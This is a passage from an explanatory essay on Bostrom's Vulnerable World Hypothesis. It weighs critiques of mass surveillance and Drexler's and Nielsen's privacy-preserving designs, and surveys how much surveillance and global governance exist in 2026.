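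Surveillance might also lead more people to attempt the attacks it is meant to prevent. Ćirković warns of this vicious circle, though the evidence that oppression makes people want to cause mass destruction is thin. If surveillance stopped 99 per cent of attacks but doubled the number attempted, successful attacks would still fall by 98 per cent. If it stopped only half, the doubling would cancel the benefit. The worst policy may be surveillance that is intrusive enough to enrage people but stops few attacks.

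### Who decides what counts as an emergency

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, worry more about the language. They draw on a theory in security studies that anyone who calls something a threat to survival also claims the right to take exceptional measures against it. Threats are usually direct and close, but *risks* may be distant and uncertain, and there will always be more of them, so measures that people accept in an emergency could become permanent and spread.

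They also ask who would speak for humanity. They suspect it would be the most powerful states and a "global security elite", whose interests would then be treated as everyone's. People have often committed violence in the name of civilization. They call VWH the most dramatic indication so far of where uncritical talk of security can lead.

Ćirković thinks these critics misunderstand Bostrom, who proposes more intrusive measures only for greater threats. Bostrom's reason for stronger policing and governance is only *pro tanto*, so other reasons may outweigh it. It supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as destroying a city, and not surveillance for drug use, protest or heresy.

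Bostrom's argument is restricted by these limits, but the equipment could be used beyond them, since a camera that can recognize a bomb-maker can also recognize a protester. One of his qualifications also gives Hobson and Corry some support. He says that a large majority of "power-weighted domestic stakeholders" should also disapprove of the acts, which might exempt something that most people condemn but the powerful want to do.

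Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of stronger governance because they are already well known. Hanson replies in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone who looks for new advantages in the far future should look just as hard for new drawbacks. He cites the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" and fears that extreme and unlikely scenarios are a poor basis for policy, since people can invent equally extreme ones in which stronger governance ruins the world. He also thinks existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gives the response to early fears about nanotechnology as an example.

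This is good advice about how to reason, but it doesn't favour weak government. Hanson himself suggests prioritising improvements in governance, so that people get more of its benefits with fewer of its drawbacks. Better government decisions would be useful whether or not the urn contains a black ball.

### Surveillance that reveals less

Bostrom hopes good design could make surveillance harder to abuse. He mentions "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must give permission before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information she legitimately needs.

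Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe the general aim as letting people use sensitive information without letting them misuse it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, lists practical tools in *Security without Dystopia*: a system can limit how many questions investigators may ask, refuse certain kinds of question, remove names, or close old records after a set time.

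Drexler sketches a system to guard against hijackings, bombs and bioterrorism. AI software inside a secure boundary has access to rich sources of information and may follow any clue, but it can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can then ask a small number of questions about that case. If the evidence is strong, they can obtain more information, much as a court can order somebody to hand over documents.

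Suppose a search requires five of seven keyholders to agree, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper request. The group would approve about one in 5,700 improper requests, whereas a single official would approve one in ten. But if each keyholder had a 90 per cent chance of approving a proper request in time, the group would still fail to approve about one in 39. That failure rate would matter little in ordinary policing but might be disastrous if a single virus could kill billions. The calculation also assumes that the keyholders decide independently, so requiring five approvals may add no protection if one president appoints all seven.

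A harder problem is that the software must monitor nearly everything to find a plotter, and whoever can change its instructions controls the whole system. The software therefore needs overseers, and somebody else must oversee them. Drexler acknowledges that large systems would be complex, harder to make reliable and difficult to trust. Bostrom adds that even if a system worked perfectly, other governments might copy it without the safeguards.

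Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and suppress catastrophic risks while protecting people's liberties at least as well as they are protected today. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks this goal may be more realistic than provably safe AI because surveillance is more naturally a monopoly, whereas provably safe AI would fail if bad actors built their own AI.

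Nielsen finds it encouraging that technology companies seem to have done much less harm than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, even though Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens. He also notes that most surveillance organizations have had little outside oversight and no effective competition, and have rarely divided the work among people with different motives. Designers therefore have many obvious improvements to try.

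Apple can't arrest anyone and its customers can leave, so the comparison with it is less reassuring than it sounds. An organization that could stop a bomb-maker would need the power that made the Stasi frightening. Nielsen isn't sure surveillance on Bostrom's scale would be worthwhile, and he suspects there are other solutions.

### How much of this exists in 2026

Much of the equipment for mass surveillance is already in place, although no country makes its whole population wear cameras. Most adults carry a phone that can record their movements. An industry forecast projected over a billion surveillance cameras worldwide by the end of 2021, more than half of them in China. *Toward Resisting AI Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025) notes that the AI systems states use to collect information about citizens can be similar to those they use to control what citizens read online.

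The Chinese authorities in Xinjiang have come closest to locking people up because software found them suspicious. According to leaked official documents that journalists published in 2019, a police data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017, and the authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. Around 10 million people live in southern Xinjiang, so about one in 640 was detained that week, roughly 16 times the rate in Bostrom's example of a hundred innocents per plotter. The authorities were also looking for signs of religious observance and disloyalty, which are very different from acts that nearly everyone condemns.

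Structured transparency exists on a smaller scale. Drexler mentions banks that look for fraud in anonymized transactions and census offices that limit what researchers can ask. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests similar tools for letting outsiders examine AI systems. Nobody has publicly demonstrated a system that could monitor a whole country for plotters while protecting everyone else's privacy.

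Global governance is patchier. A comment on *The Technology of Liberalism* argues that people built a limited and fairly competent form of world government after the atomic bomb. The best evidence is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear material in most countries. Other inspectors had confirmed by 2023 that countries had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons, although Syria had hidden some. The treaty against biological weapons still has no inspectors.

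UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the closest thing to Bostrom's duty to police. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It sets no automatic penalty for states that don't comply, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action against itself or an ally.

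Drexler cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let the United States and Russia photograph each other's military sites from aircraft, as a successful example of limited transparency. But the United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

Bostrom observed in 2019 that states were getting better at monitoring their own citizens much faster than the world was moving towards effective global governance. That still seems to be true. Developing surveillance before global governance is risky because stronger control at home could make Type-2a vulnerabilities worse.
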